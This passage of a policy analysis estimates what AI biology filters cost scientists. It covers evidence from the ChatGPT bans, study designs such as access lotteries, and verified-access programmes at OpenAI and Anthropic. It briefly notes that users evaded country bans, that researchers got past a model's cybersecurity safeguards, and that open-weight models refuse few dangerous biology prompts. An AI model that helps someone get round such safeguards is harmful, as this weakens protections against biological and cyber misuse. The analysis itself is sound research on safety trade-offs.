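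A gap in months also has to be converted into a loss per task before it can be used in the formula. Epoch AI equates its four months with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which could matter a great deal for some tasks and not at all for others. A blocked scientist is also choosing between an open-weight model and the closed model she can still use, rather than the best closed one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score matches that of Claude Fable 5.1, so a biologist whose requests to Fable 5.1 fall back to the weaker Opus 5 might get better help from Kimi, if its general ability carries over to her subject.

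### Evidence from bans on ChatGPT

Two natural experiments show what people did when access to a whole AI tool was restricted. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists there used it anyway. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They applied the classifier to about 234,000 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology and medicine, and 106,000 in other fields.

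By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% from countries with legal access to ChatGPT. Across biology and medicine, the flagged share was 7.9 percentage points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable, after adjusting for month and whether the field was computational. China's first major legal alternative reached the public only at the end of that August, so it can't explain the difference. Bao and colleagues point to a quick trade in accounts and intermediary services.

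The study shows that many scientists got around the restriction, but it is weaker evidence that the restriction had no effect. Chinese scientists may have wanted help with English so much that even more would have used ChatGPT if it had been legal. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still about two points higher in the restricted ones. But demand could differ between China and, say, South Korea for other reasons, and there was no earlier period of free access to compare with.

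They also found no difference in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major competitor. That result means little, because the restriction could have halved use without the study detecting it. The classifier flagged only about 3% of biology and medicine preprints in those weeks, and it had wrongly flagged just over 2% before ChatGPT existed. Real use was around 1%, and the margin of error was almost two points either way.

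Italy's ban is a cleaner experiment because it started suddenly. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, and access returned on 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing new software on a given day fell by about 50% for two working days, then recovered. Their total activity did not fall, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

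Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that version with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison group, and used broader measures of output over four working days before and after the ban. They found no significant effect on output overall, so the 50% figure is not a good estimate of a block's effect. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been failing to spot its mistakes. Experienced programmers were largely unaffected, although their output fell by about a fifth in a comparison within individual projects.

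Neither version had data on who used ChatGPT, so Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for workarounds indirectly, through Google searches and data on an anonymity network. Italian searches for software that hides a user's location jumped on the first working day of the ban, then fell back over the next three working days.

Most programmers in the sample may not have been using ChatGPT, so a large effect on those who were might not have shown up in the average. On a typical day, 23% of the programmers recorded some output, and a fall of up to about 4% in that share would be within the margin of error. If one programmer in ten relied on ChatGPT, that group's output could have fallen by nearly 40% without contradicting the result. A study of all biologists could miss the harm to virologists in the same way.

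A user who got around either ban had the same model as before, but a biology filter blocks requests by subject, wherever the user is. A blocked biologist therefore needs a different model, so she is more exposed to differences in quality. The bans also came when AI was much less useful for research. In Bao and colleagues' data, preprints written with ChatGPT's help got slightly more views but not detectably more citations, so scientists who went without it may have lost little.

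### How substitutes affect safety

In SecureBio's benchmark, even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio concluded that the best safeguards on closed models give "little practical security" if capable, permissive alternatives are free to download. A good substitute can therefore reduce both the harm a restriction does to research and the security it provides.

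The next table shows how the two interact if a scientist loses five hours on a blocked task without a substitute and half an hour with one, and if the restriction does nothing to stop an attacker who has a substitute. The last column divides the hours lost by the share of the safety benefit that remains.

| Scientists with a substitute | Attackers with a substitute | Hours lost per blocked task | Safety benefit remaining | Hours lost per unit of benefit |
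|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.75 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.95 | 10% | 9.5 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.95 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 90% | 4.1 | 10% | 41 |

When both groups have equal access to substitutes, the loss to science and the safety benefit both shrink, but the benefit shrinks faster because switching to a substitute still burdens scientists. When 90% of each group has substitutes, science loses almost twice as much per unit of safety as when nobody has them. Reporting only that workarounds have made the loss to science small would miss this.

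A restriction works best in the situation in the fourth row, where the substitute is good enough for most research but not for the most dangerous tasks. Cybersecurity provides some evidence that this can happen. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by an organisation that campaigns for open software, concludes that open and closed models do equally well on tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but that closed models do better on longer ones. British and American government testers found a wide gap on the more dangerous tasks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the best closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it failed the hardest levels of a test of breaking into software, even though its safeguards did not block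 the requests.

The available comparison for biology is older and less reassuring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on troubleshooting and practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Closed models have improved greatly since then, so the gap may have widened, but it may not be as wide as in cybersecurity. A wide gap would also hurt the scientists doing the hardest legitimate work, such as virologists, because their substitutes for the restricted models would fall short.

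The other way to reach the fourth row is through substitutes that suit honest users better than dishonest ones. A virologist can ask a colleague, but someone planning an attack would risk exposure by asking. Account monitoring by a rival provider may also deter an attacker, while a scientist with nothing to hide has little reason to mind it.

The fifth row describes the worst outcome, which is plausible where attackers are more persistent than scientists. A hospital may allow its staff only one AI provider, and a researcher with a deadline may give up after two refusals. A state-backed group has time and money to look for alternatives. Anthropic believes that such groups routinely get around its access controls.

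If open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, a restriction on the newest closed model withholds four months of progress from attackers, and defenders can use that time to prepare. But the benefit of a filter on any particular model fades as open-weight models catch up with it, while the filter continues to hinder scientists who can't switch models. A developer could reasonably loosen the filter on an older model once an open-weight model matches it on dangerous biology tasks. Matching it on a general index, as Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, is not enough to justify loosening the filter.

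SecureBio would rather close the gaps between providers. *BioTIER* proposes a minimum standard that all leading developers could adopt, so that nobody could get from one model what another refuses. This would make closed models harder to misuse but would also remove a scientist's easiest workaround. If the 45 tasks that went to a rival in the first table were divided proportionally among the other responses, each false positive would lose scientists about 3 hours on average, up from 1.8. Any developer uninterested in the standard could still release an open-weight model that ignores it.

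### Hidden costs of switching

The time a scientist spends moving a task is the easiest part of s to record, but she may also get a worse answer without realising it. On the saponin question, models often repeated a claim that the method misses RNA viruses, citing a study that had not looked for any. Quick noticed the error because he knows the field. A scientist who has learned where her usual model goes wrong has to learn this again for a new one. Any mistakes she misses will show up later as failed experiments, which she may never trace back to the refusal.

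Switching can also weaken privacy. Constantinides and Quick reached all the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different hosts. That was harmless for a question about published work, but a laboratory with patient data or unpublished sequences would be sharing them with at least one more company. Running an open-weight model on the laboratory's own computers avoids this, but it can take substantial computing resources and expertise (*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, 2026). A scientist who needs full privacy is therefore unlikely to get an answer for five cents, and an estimator should not use the price of a hosted model for a laboratory that would have to run its own.

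Splitting a project between systems makes its records harder to follow. The first provider's log ends at the refusal, and the second's begins with whatever the scientist pasted in. The reasoning that connects them may exist only in her memory. A colleague who tries to reproduce the analysis a year later could lose days. Laboratories that must document their methods for a regulator may have to repeat the work in an approved system.

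Finally, sensitive research may move to places where fewer people can see it. A provider can review its own traffic for signs of misuse, but it can't see how people use a model they have downloaded. If virologists take their dual-use work to open-weight models, the provider also loses examples of legitimate requests that it could have used to make its filter more accurate. This loss of oversight reduces the restriction's safety benefit, so an estimator should subtract it from that benefit and not also count it as a scientific cost.

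## Designing a study that isolates the effect

A causal study compares the work of scientists under a restriction with that of similar unrestricted scientists, and attributes the difference to the restriction. This comparison captures workarounds and some of the work that nobody would otherwise have attempted, both of which the formula for scientific cost has to estimate separately. Developers changed access to their strongest models several times in 2026, but so close together that the effects of each change are hard to separate. Assigning access by lottery would give a much clearer answer.

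| Date in 2026 | Change | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, its life science model | Approved US organisations |
| Early June | OpenAI opened an updated Rosalind more widely | Approved organisations worldwide |
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked | All customers |
| 12 June | Export controls cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customers |
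| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity filter | All customers, though later on some cloud services |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter | Mainly people with everyday, educational and clinical questions |
| 27 August | Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 subscription seats | Heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories |
| 1 September | Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 | All customers |

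### The export control episode

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 18 full days offline.

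An event study follows an outcome before and after a dated change and looks for a break at that date. It assumes that nothing else would have moved the outcome at the same time. The June cut-off is almost useless for studying biology this way, even though it was sudden and had nothing to do with how anyone's research was going. Fable had been available for only three days, so few scientists could have come to rely on it. Its filter was also diverting nearly all biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online, so biologists mainly lost Fable's help with other work, such as coding.

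There was no unaffected group of users to compare with either, since Americans lost access too. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, while foreign partners were still waiting. But only partners working on defensive cybersecurity had Mythos 5, so comparing these groups can't show how losing access affected biology. A possible substitute, OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 model, also became harder to get. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners.

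The episode is still useful as a placebo test, which applies a method to a case where the true effect should be close to zero. If a study finds that biologists' laboratory work fell sharply during the 12 weekdays without Fable, the method is probably measuring something else, such as the start of the summer holidays.

Computational scientists did lose something in June, but the return of access did not fully restore their earlier conditions. Anthropic says the new cybersecurity filter flags harmless coding requests more often. Most subscribers could use Fable within their normal limits only until 7 July, after which they had to pay for usage credits.

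### Difference-in-differences on the August change

The August update is more promising because it split biology in two. Many clinical and educational questions stopped triggering the filter, while Anthropic kept virology, toxicology and molecular design restricted. Both groups lived through the same summer and the same model releases, so a difference-in-differences design can compare them:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

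The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update.

Suppose a study recruits 600 clinical researchers and 400 virologists and toxicologists, and asks them to record every research task they finish, with any tool or none. Anthropic's logs could not provide this record, because a task that Fable blocked and a rival model finished would look like lost work. The period before the change runs from 8 July, after the subscription offer ended, to 6 August. The period after runs from 7 to 26 August, ending just before the offer of seats to scientists. The figures are invented.

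| Tasks finished per person per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical researchers | 8.0 | 9.4 | +1.4 |
| Virologists and toxicologists | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Difference | | | +0.9 |

The expected figure for the clinical researchers without the update is 8.5 tasks a week, so an extra 0.9 is a gain of about 11%. If the trends were parallel in percentage terms instead, the expected figure would be 8.7 (8.0 × 6.5/6.0), and the gain would be about 8%. The analyst has to choose between these assumptions before seeing the results.

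The study should then divide the gain in finished tasks by the number of blocks removed. Suppose the clinical researchers attempt ten tasks a week, and the share that Fable blocks falls from 40% to 6%. That removes 3.4 blocks a week and adds 0.9 finished tasks, or about 0.26 per block removed. The researchers had presumably been finishing most of the other blocked tasks some other way. The study should also record hours, to measure how much time those workarounds take.

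If individual changes have a standard deviation of 4 tasks a week, the standard error is √(4²/600 + 4²/400), or 0.26, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 1.4 tasks. This interval is too narrow because it treats each person as independent, when a conference or grant deadline can affect a whole subfield at once. If subfields drift by about 0.5 tasks a week and each group contains only one subfield, the interval widens to between −0.6 and 2.4. Spreading the same people over 20 clinical subfields and 10 restricted ones narrows it to between 0.3 and 1.5. Recruiting from more subfields therefore helps much more than recruiting more virologists.

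An event-study version calculates the gap between the groups for each week. The gap should be steady through July and widen after 7 August. If it was already widening in July, the groups were on different paths and the estimate is unreliable. This check has only about four weeks of data, because Fable was offline for most of June.

The fallback model also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 sometime between 30 June and 7 August. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the new model dealt with many users' complaints about Fable's refusals of harmless science questions. If virologists were still learning to get more out of Opus 5 in August, their improvement would make the effect of the update look too small. A second comparison group that rarely encountered the filter, such as astronomers, would help detect this. If the two comparisons give very different estimates,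 neither is very reliable.

This study would measure what clinical researchers gained when the filter loosened. Even a perfect version couldn't show what virologists lose because of the remaining restrictions.

### Staged openings and near misses

Access programmes often admit people in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a launch limited to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that the preview opened to eligible organisations worldwide about seven weeks later. A study could compare approved US organisations with foreign ones that later qualified, over the weeks when only the US organisations had access.

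US drug companies may have been speeding up anyway, so a better comparison might be between the US and European laboratories of one multinational company, if they do similar work and do not share results too freely. The seven weeks are also too short to measure most research outcomes. Comparing the groups after June would not solve this, because foreign organisations received an updated model then and the US ones already had weeks of practice. Rosalind had extra training in biology, so the result would not isolate the effect of lifting a filter either.

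Researchers could also compare applicants who narrowly won a place on a scored programme with those who narrowly missed out. Under the rules of its AI for Science programme, for example, Anthropic gives free usage credits to the highest-scoring eligible applicants. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably very similar, so a later difference in their output is good evidence that the credits had an effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if reviewers adjust scores to get favoured applicants over the cutoff, and it measures the effect only for borderline applicants. Credits pay for more use of a model without necessarily removing any restriction, but a programme that lifts restrictions could score its applicants in the same way, which would allow the same comparison.

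### Randomised access

In an access lottery, the developer vets all applicants first and then gives access to a random selection of those who pass. Applicants who win the draw should therefore be similar to those who lose it in talent, funding and enthusiasm, apart from random variation. The draw adds no security risk beyond that of the programme, because every entrant has passed the same checks. It is also fair when qualified applicants outnumber places.

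Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic could isolate the effect of those safeguards unusually well by assigning access to Mythos by lottery. Winners would use Mythos and the others would use Fable, with the same usage allowance. If winners also received free credits, the study would measure the effect of the credits as well.

A developer that wants to admit everyone can randomise each applicant's start date instead. With 1,200 approved applicants, it might admit 200 chosen at random each month for six months. Each month's newcomers and those still waiting then form comparable groups. People are more likely to keep sending in data if they know they will get access. But the comparison ends when the last group joins, so this design suits outcomes that change within weeks better than it suits published papers.

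*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, of how AI access affects people's performance. One expert saw phased product launches as a missed opportunity, since companies can't give a new technology to everyone at once anyway and could coordinate the timing with academics at little expense.

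Randomisation can go wrong when participants are unwilling to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 57 experienced software developers to list their upcoming tasks, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI probably mattered most. AI appeared to cut working time by 18% for developers from an earlier METR study and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true effect is probably larger.

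An access lottery avoids much of this problem because people who lose the draw keep the model they already had. They may still lose interest and stop reporting, so the study should pay both groups for their reports and, where possible, collect outcomes from public records.

The developer also has to decide whether to randomise requests, people or laboratories. If it randomised requests, it would send half of the flagged requests from vetted scientists to the full model and half to the fallback. This would give many observations per person and a direct estimate of v, the loss from a blocked task, as long as scientists cannot resubmit a request until it gets through. But a scientist who never knows whether her next request will work won't plan a new project around the model, so this design would miss D, the value of work never attempted. Randomising people captures more of D, and randomising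 whole laboratories also stops scientists with full access from running requests for labmates without it.

### How many scientists a study needs

An approximate rule for the number of people in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × (CV/δ)²

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the outcome divided by its mean, and δ is the proportional change the study is designed to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are standard for a study with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ.

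| People needed per group | 10% change | 20% change | 50% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV = 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 16 |
| CV = 1 | 1,600 | 400 | 64 |
| CV = 2 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 256 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, and most existing trials are far too small to detect modest effects. The studies Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups and a coefficient of variation of 1, a study could reliably detect only changes of about 54% or more (4 × 1/√55). Such a study would probably miss an effect as large as the 35–40% shortfall in US stem cell research.

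Imperfect take-up increases the sample size a study needs. Suppose 70% of lottery winners use the less restricted model, while 20% of the others find an equivalent elsewhere. The groups then differ in access by only 50 percentage points, so a 10% effect of using the model appears as a 5% difference between them. With a coefficient of variation of 1, the study needs 6,400 people per group instead of 1,600. The effect is diluted in the same way if half of the participants rarely encounter the filter, which is a good reason to recruit virologists and protein designers before biologists in general.

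Randomising laboratories instead of individuals also increases the required sample size, because colleagues tend to have similar outcomes. With five people per laboratory and a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues' outcomes, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. A study that would otherwise need 1,600 people per group would need 2,880.

Adjusting for data collected before random assignment can reduce the required sample size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, reports that developers in METR's trial estimated how long each task would take before they knew whether they could use AI, and that the analysis adjusted for those estimates. If scientists' earlier output has a correlation of 0.7 with their later output, adjusting for it removes about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49) and reduces the required sample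 from 1,600 to about 820.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies", and that such studies should instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. That is sensible advice for a first study, which might follow 20 virologists closely to learn what they do after a model blocks a request. But the argument holds only if nobody needs a single unambiguous answer from the study. A developer deciding whether an access programme justifies its expense needs at least a rough number, which a study of 20 virologists can't provide.

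### Choosing outcomes that move in time

| Outcome | When it could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks completed | Within days | People can split tasks or do them less well |
| Time to a finished analysis | Weeks to months | Slow projects may be unfinished when the study ends |
| Preprints | Several months to a year | Early ones report work done before the change |
| Published papers | One to three years | Access will have changed many times by then |

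A study should name one main outcome in advance, normally one of the first two, and treat the others as later checks. Counting tasks takes care, because developers in METR's trial said they chose different kinds of task when they had AI and sometimes produced work of different quality. Experts who do not know which group the work came from should therefore grade a sample of it. The developers also struggled to record their hours, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

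The time researchers take to finish an analysis is a relatively direct measure of what scientists care about. Dropping unfinished projects would hide the worst delays, so the study must keep them in the data. It can do this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

Preprints are public and carry dates and subject labels, so outsiders can count them without a developer's help. But each scientist posts few of them. If scientists average 0.5 preprints in three months, chance alone gives a coefficient of variation of about 1.4, so detecting a 10% change takes at least 3,200 people per group.

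### Models, users and applicants that change

Developers release new models almost every month and may adjust a filter without telling anyone. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that one model had begun refusing far more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. If both groups in a lottery get an update on the same day, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing product. If only one group gets it, any difference between the groups may partly reflect the update. The best protection is to keep the model and its filter fixed for the length of the study. If that isn't possible, participants can record the exact model, the time and any fallback for each piece of work, as IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* advises.

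The study should let blocked scientists switch to another provider, because workarounds are part of the restriction's real effect. But if people in the comparison group borrow accounts from those who won access, the difference in access between the groups shrinks. Paskov and colleagues' experts suggest an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Analysts can then use the admissions to estimate how much the groups really differed in access. Dropping the participants who admit to it would be a mistake, because they probably needed access most.

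Participants also know which group they are in. Winners may work harder because they feel lucky, and some people in the waiting group may put off a project until they get access. A fixed, known start date for everyone makes postponement more likely, so the study should check whether the waiting group's output falls just after the draw.

A lottery measures the effect only on people who applied. They probably expect to gain more than other scientists, and they have the time and institutional support to complete an application. Multiplying their average gain by the number of biologists in a country would overstate the benefit to those with little use for the model, and would still miss hospital staff who need it badly but can't apply. Helping a random sample of eligible non-applicants to apply, then entering them in the same draw, would partly correct this.

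### What developers would have to release

Outsiders can date many filter changes by sending the same set of test requests every day, and they can count preprints. For most of the rest they depend on developers. A useful release would contain:

- a dated list of every change to a model, filter or fallback, including changes that the developer did not announce;
- weekly numbers of tasks, blocks and fallbacks by subfield, country and type of account, going back to before each change;
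- the number of accounts in each subfield that stopped using the model;
- application dates, scores, decisions and waiting times for everyone who applied to an access programme, including those who failed or gave up;
- the result of any random draw, with consent to link participants to their later publications.

None of this requires a developer to publish scientists' prompts or the rules its filter follows. Data on small subfields could still identify individual laboratories, so the developer might publish only totals for groups of at least 20 accounts and let approved researchers analyse the more detailed data on a secure system. The researchers should also obtain the right to publish before they begin. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts said that contracts can guarantee this, though a research group that depends on a developer for access is in a weak position to insist on it.

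Anthropic usually stores prompts for at most 30 days, so researchers have to arrange a study before the blocks happen. Anthropic is also preparing a system in which large customers store their own prompts and answers while automated checks run on them. Researchers would then have to ask each drug company or university for its records, as well as the developer.

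## Setting up tiered and verified access

An access lottery needs a pool of vetted applicants, so a developer first has to decide whom to vet, what to check and which restrictions to lift. Tiered access gives different users different levels of restriction on the same or similar models. Verified access reserves the lighter restrictions for people or institutions whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic both run verified access programmes for biology that mainly vet organisations. Vetting organisations gives the developer someone to hold responsible, but it shuts out scientists whose employers can't or won't apply.

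### Whom to verify

A developer can verify a person, a laboratory, an institution or a single project. Verifying individuals suits independent scientists, and people can keep their approval when they change jobs. But the developer has to do every check itself, and no employer oversees how the person uses the model. Verifying an institution covers many scientists at once and involves an employer that knows its staff and can discipline them. However, a university may have thousands of researchers the developer knows nothing about. Approving a single project is the narrowest option. Reviewers know what kinds of request to expect, but a laboratory with six projects may need six approvals.

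OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for biology work on the company's main models, and only organisations can apply. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. The approved uses are broad, including vaccine development, genomics, supervised teaching and due diligence on life science companies. An organisation without a signed contract can apply under OpenAI's standard service agreement, which removes an obstacle that applicants to the company's Special Access Program face.

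Anthropic also approves organisations, but it limits who inside them can use the approval. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an administrator of the organisation's account applies, and Anthropic issues a "grant" if it approves. The administrator then attaches the grant to a workspace, a separate section of the account, and adds the approved users. A university could therefore hold a grant that only its virology group can use.

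Verifying a project takes little extra work when someone is already reviewing it for another reason. Applicants for Anthropic's rare disease research grants, for example, described their projects to get free usage credits, and Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Reviewers who have read a research plan to decide whether to fund it already know most of what they need to judge an exemption.

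Controlled access to genomic data combines several of these checks. To get individual-level data from dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health's database of genetic and health information, a senior researcher describes a project, an official at her institution co-signs the application, and a committee reviews the proposed use. Approval lasts a year. The checks are meant to protect the people whose data dbGaP holds, not to prevent weapons, but the administrative work is similar. Estimates of AI access delays based on dbGaP should include the time an application spends inside the institution as well as the committee's review.

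Some offers that resemble verified access only lower the price for scientists. When Anthropic offered scientists subscription seats in August, it said that biologists and chemists would still be limited to its Opus models. OpenAI plans to give 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free access to its strongest general models through 2027. Anyone estimating the effect of restrictions should count these researchers as less restricted only if the provider confirms that it has loosened their filters.

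### What to check

OpenAI relies heavily on what applicants say about themselves. On the form, they confirm that their organisation has policies on misconduct and a way to report it, a named person who oversees access to the programme, and basic controls against misuse by insiders. OpenAI's examples of these controls are periodic access reviews and background checks "where appropriate". It can ask for further documents before or after approval, and it treats false or outdated information as a serious breach of contract.

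Self-declaration is much quicker than the FBI check that select agent rules require for each person, but applicants can easily lie, so its security value depends on how often OpenAI follows up. OpenAI could limit the burden by accepting declarations from everyone and inspecting a random sample, with a higher chance of inspection for applicants who want the most sensitive capabilities. A 5% chance of inspection may deter a university with a reputation to lose, but probably not a front company set up to get access.

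*Know Your Scientist* proposes adapting the checks that banks make on their customers. Its three tiers are successive layers of protection rather than levels of access. First, research institutions vouch for their scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. Software then screens a model's outputs, such as protein sequences, for resemblance to known hazards. Finally, the provider looks for patterns of use that don't fit the research a scientist has declared. Universities already know who works for them, so the first layer would need little new administration. However, scientists without an institution have nobody to vouch for them, and the second layer will tend to miss dangerous proteins that don't resemble known ones.

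### What to unlock

Verification rarely removes every restriction. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved scientists use Claude Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, but keeps all other safeguards in place. An approved virologist may still be blocked, so an estimator should measure her blocked share, b, instead of setting it to zero.

SecureBio's *BioTIER* benchmark could help test whether a programme gives verified users the right level of access. An evaluator with a verified account could ask the 149 dual-use questions that SecureBio reserves for verified researchers and the 249 that it thinks models should refuse for almost everyone. If the model still refused 60 of the 149, approved scientists would be getting answers to only about 60% of the questions SecureBio thinks it should answer for them. If it answered most of the 249,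 the developer would have unlocked too much. The result would reflect SecureBio's view of what scientists need, so practising virologists should also review the questions.

A developer can grant access by model as well as by subject. OpenAI has one programme for biology on its main models and another for GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers in October, all of which include the company's most capable models. The tiers must therefore differ in what users may do with the models, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work.

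Loosening the filters on a slightly weaker model may give scientists most of the benefit. Anthropic reports that in a 24-hour test of designing new binding proteins, Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, only 2.5 points below Mythos 5.2's 85.1%. If Opus also adds less risk, the developer could reasonably ask for less evidence before unlocking it. The developer would first have to measure that risk, because a model that is almost as good at designing useful proteins may be almost as good at designing harmful ones.

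### The programmes in late 2026

The main programmes opened in stages. GPT-Rosalind began as a US preview in April, available to customers in ChatGPT, in Codex and through the API. *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI released a separate life sciences plugin for Codex more widely, so scientists outside the programme got some of the tools but not the model. The preview opened to organisations worldwide in June. On 11 September, OpenAI ended it and announced prices that would apply from 5 October. OpenAI must still review API users' eligibility and approve their organisations.

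OpenAI also plans to give advanced models to vetted partners, including governments, who build tools against biological threats, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. On the application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI offers free API use for projects such as disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and the development of vaccines and treatments. Applicants can propose a new tool or ask for help with one they have already built. OpenAI approves projects as well as organisations, judging each proposal by how much it would improve society's resilience.

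Anthropic's programme is newer. The company had enrolled its first participants by late August, in partnership with the US government. In early September the programme was still invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations, as R&D World reported. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

| Programme | Who can get access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Main models for approved biology work |
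| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | Specialised life science model |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense Program | Researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organisations with defensive projects | Free use of Rosalind through the API |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life science organisations | Mythos, with safeguards for professional research |
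| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Qualifying security teams, in three tiers | Mythos and other leading models with fewer cybersecurity blocks |

The differences between these programmes affect estimates of scientific cost. A vaccine group at a large European university could have applied for Rosalind months before it could apply for Mythos. A scientist who relied on Claude for data analysis would have had to move some of her work to OpenAI in the meantime or accept answers from a weaker Claude model.

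### How to monitor use

Verified users get help with more dangerous tasks than the public does, so developers usually ask to see more of how they use it. Anthropic stores prompts for 30 days by default, including for Mythos, which could be a serious obstacle for a drug company that doesn't let outsiders store its unpublished sequences. Anthropic is preparing a system that would remove this obstacle by letting customers store the data themselves. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets eligible security customers keep an existing arrangement under which it retains nothing, but it mentions no such exception for life scientists.

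Under the new system, the customer's own staff will do any human review by default. They are well placed to recognise a normal experiment, and they can ask a colleague about an odd request within minutes. But this offers little protection if the institution itself is doing something dangerous. For the most sensitive capabilities, a developer could require that some alerts also go to an outside reviewer.

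OpenAI's contract requires customers to do some of the monitoring. The organisation's named lead has to watch how people use the programme, and the organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. The short deadline helps OpenAI act before a stolen account is used to do much damage. But it also gives cautious universities a reason to report trivial incidents, such as forgotten passwords, which could make serious cases harder to spot.

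Small administrative rules can interrupt research too. Some Anthropic programmes limit the number of users, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all the workspaces using the grant lose access until the number comes down. If a laboratory with 20 approved seats added a summer student as its twenty-first user, all 20 existing users could lose access to the model. Refusing to add the student would enforce the limit equally well without interrupting anyone else's work.

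### When access should end

Access should end when a scientist leaves, when a project finishes or when the organisation no longer meets the conditions. OpenAI's terms rely on the customer to report such changes and set no fixed renewal date. OpenAI can also suspend or end access, without a refund, whenever it considers this necessary for safety. This power helps in an emergency, but it means a laboratory planning a two-year project can't be sure of having the model in the second year. A cautious laboratory head may therefore avoid building her methods around it, and the resulting loss should be counted in D, the value of work never attempted.

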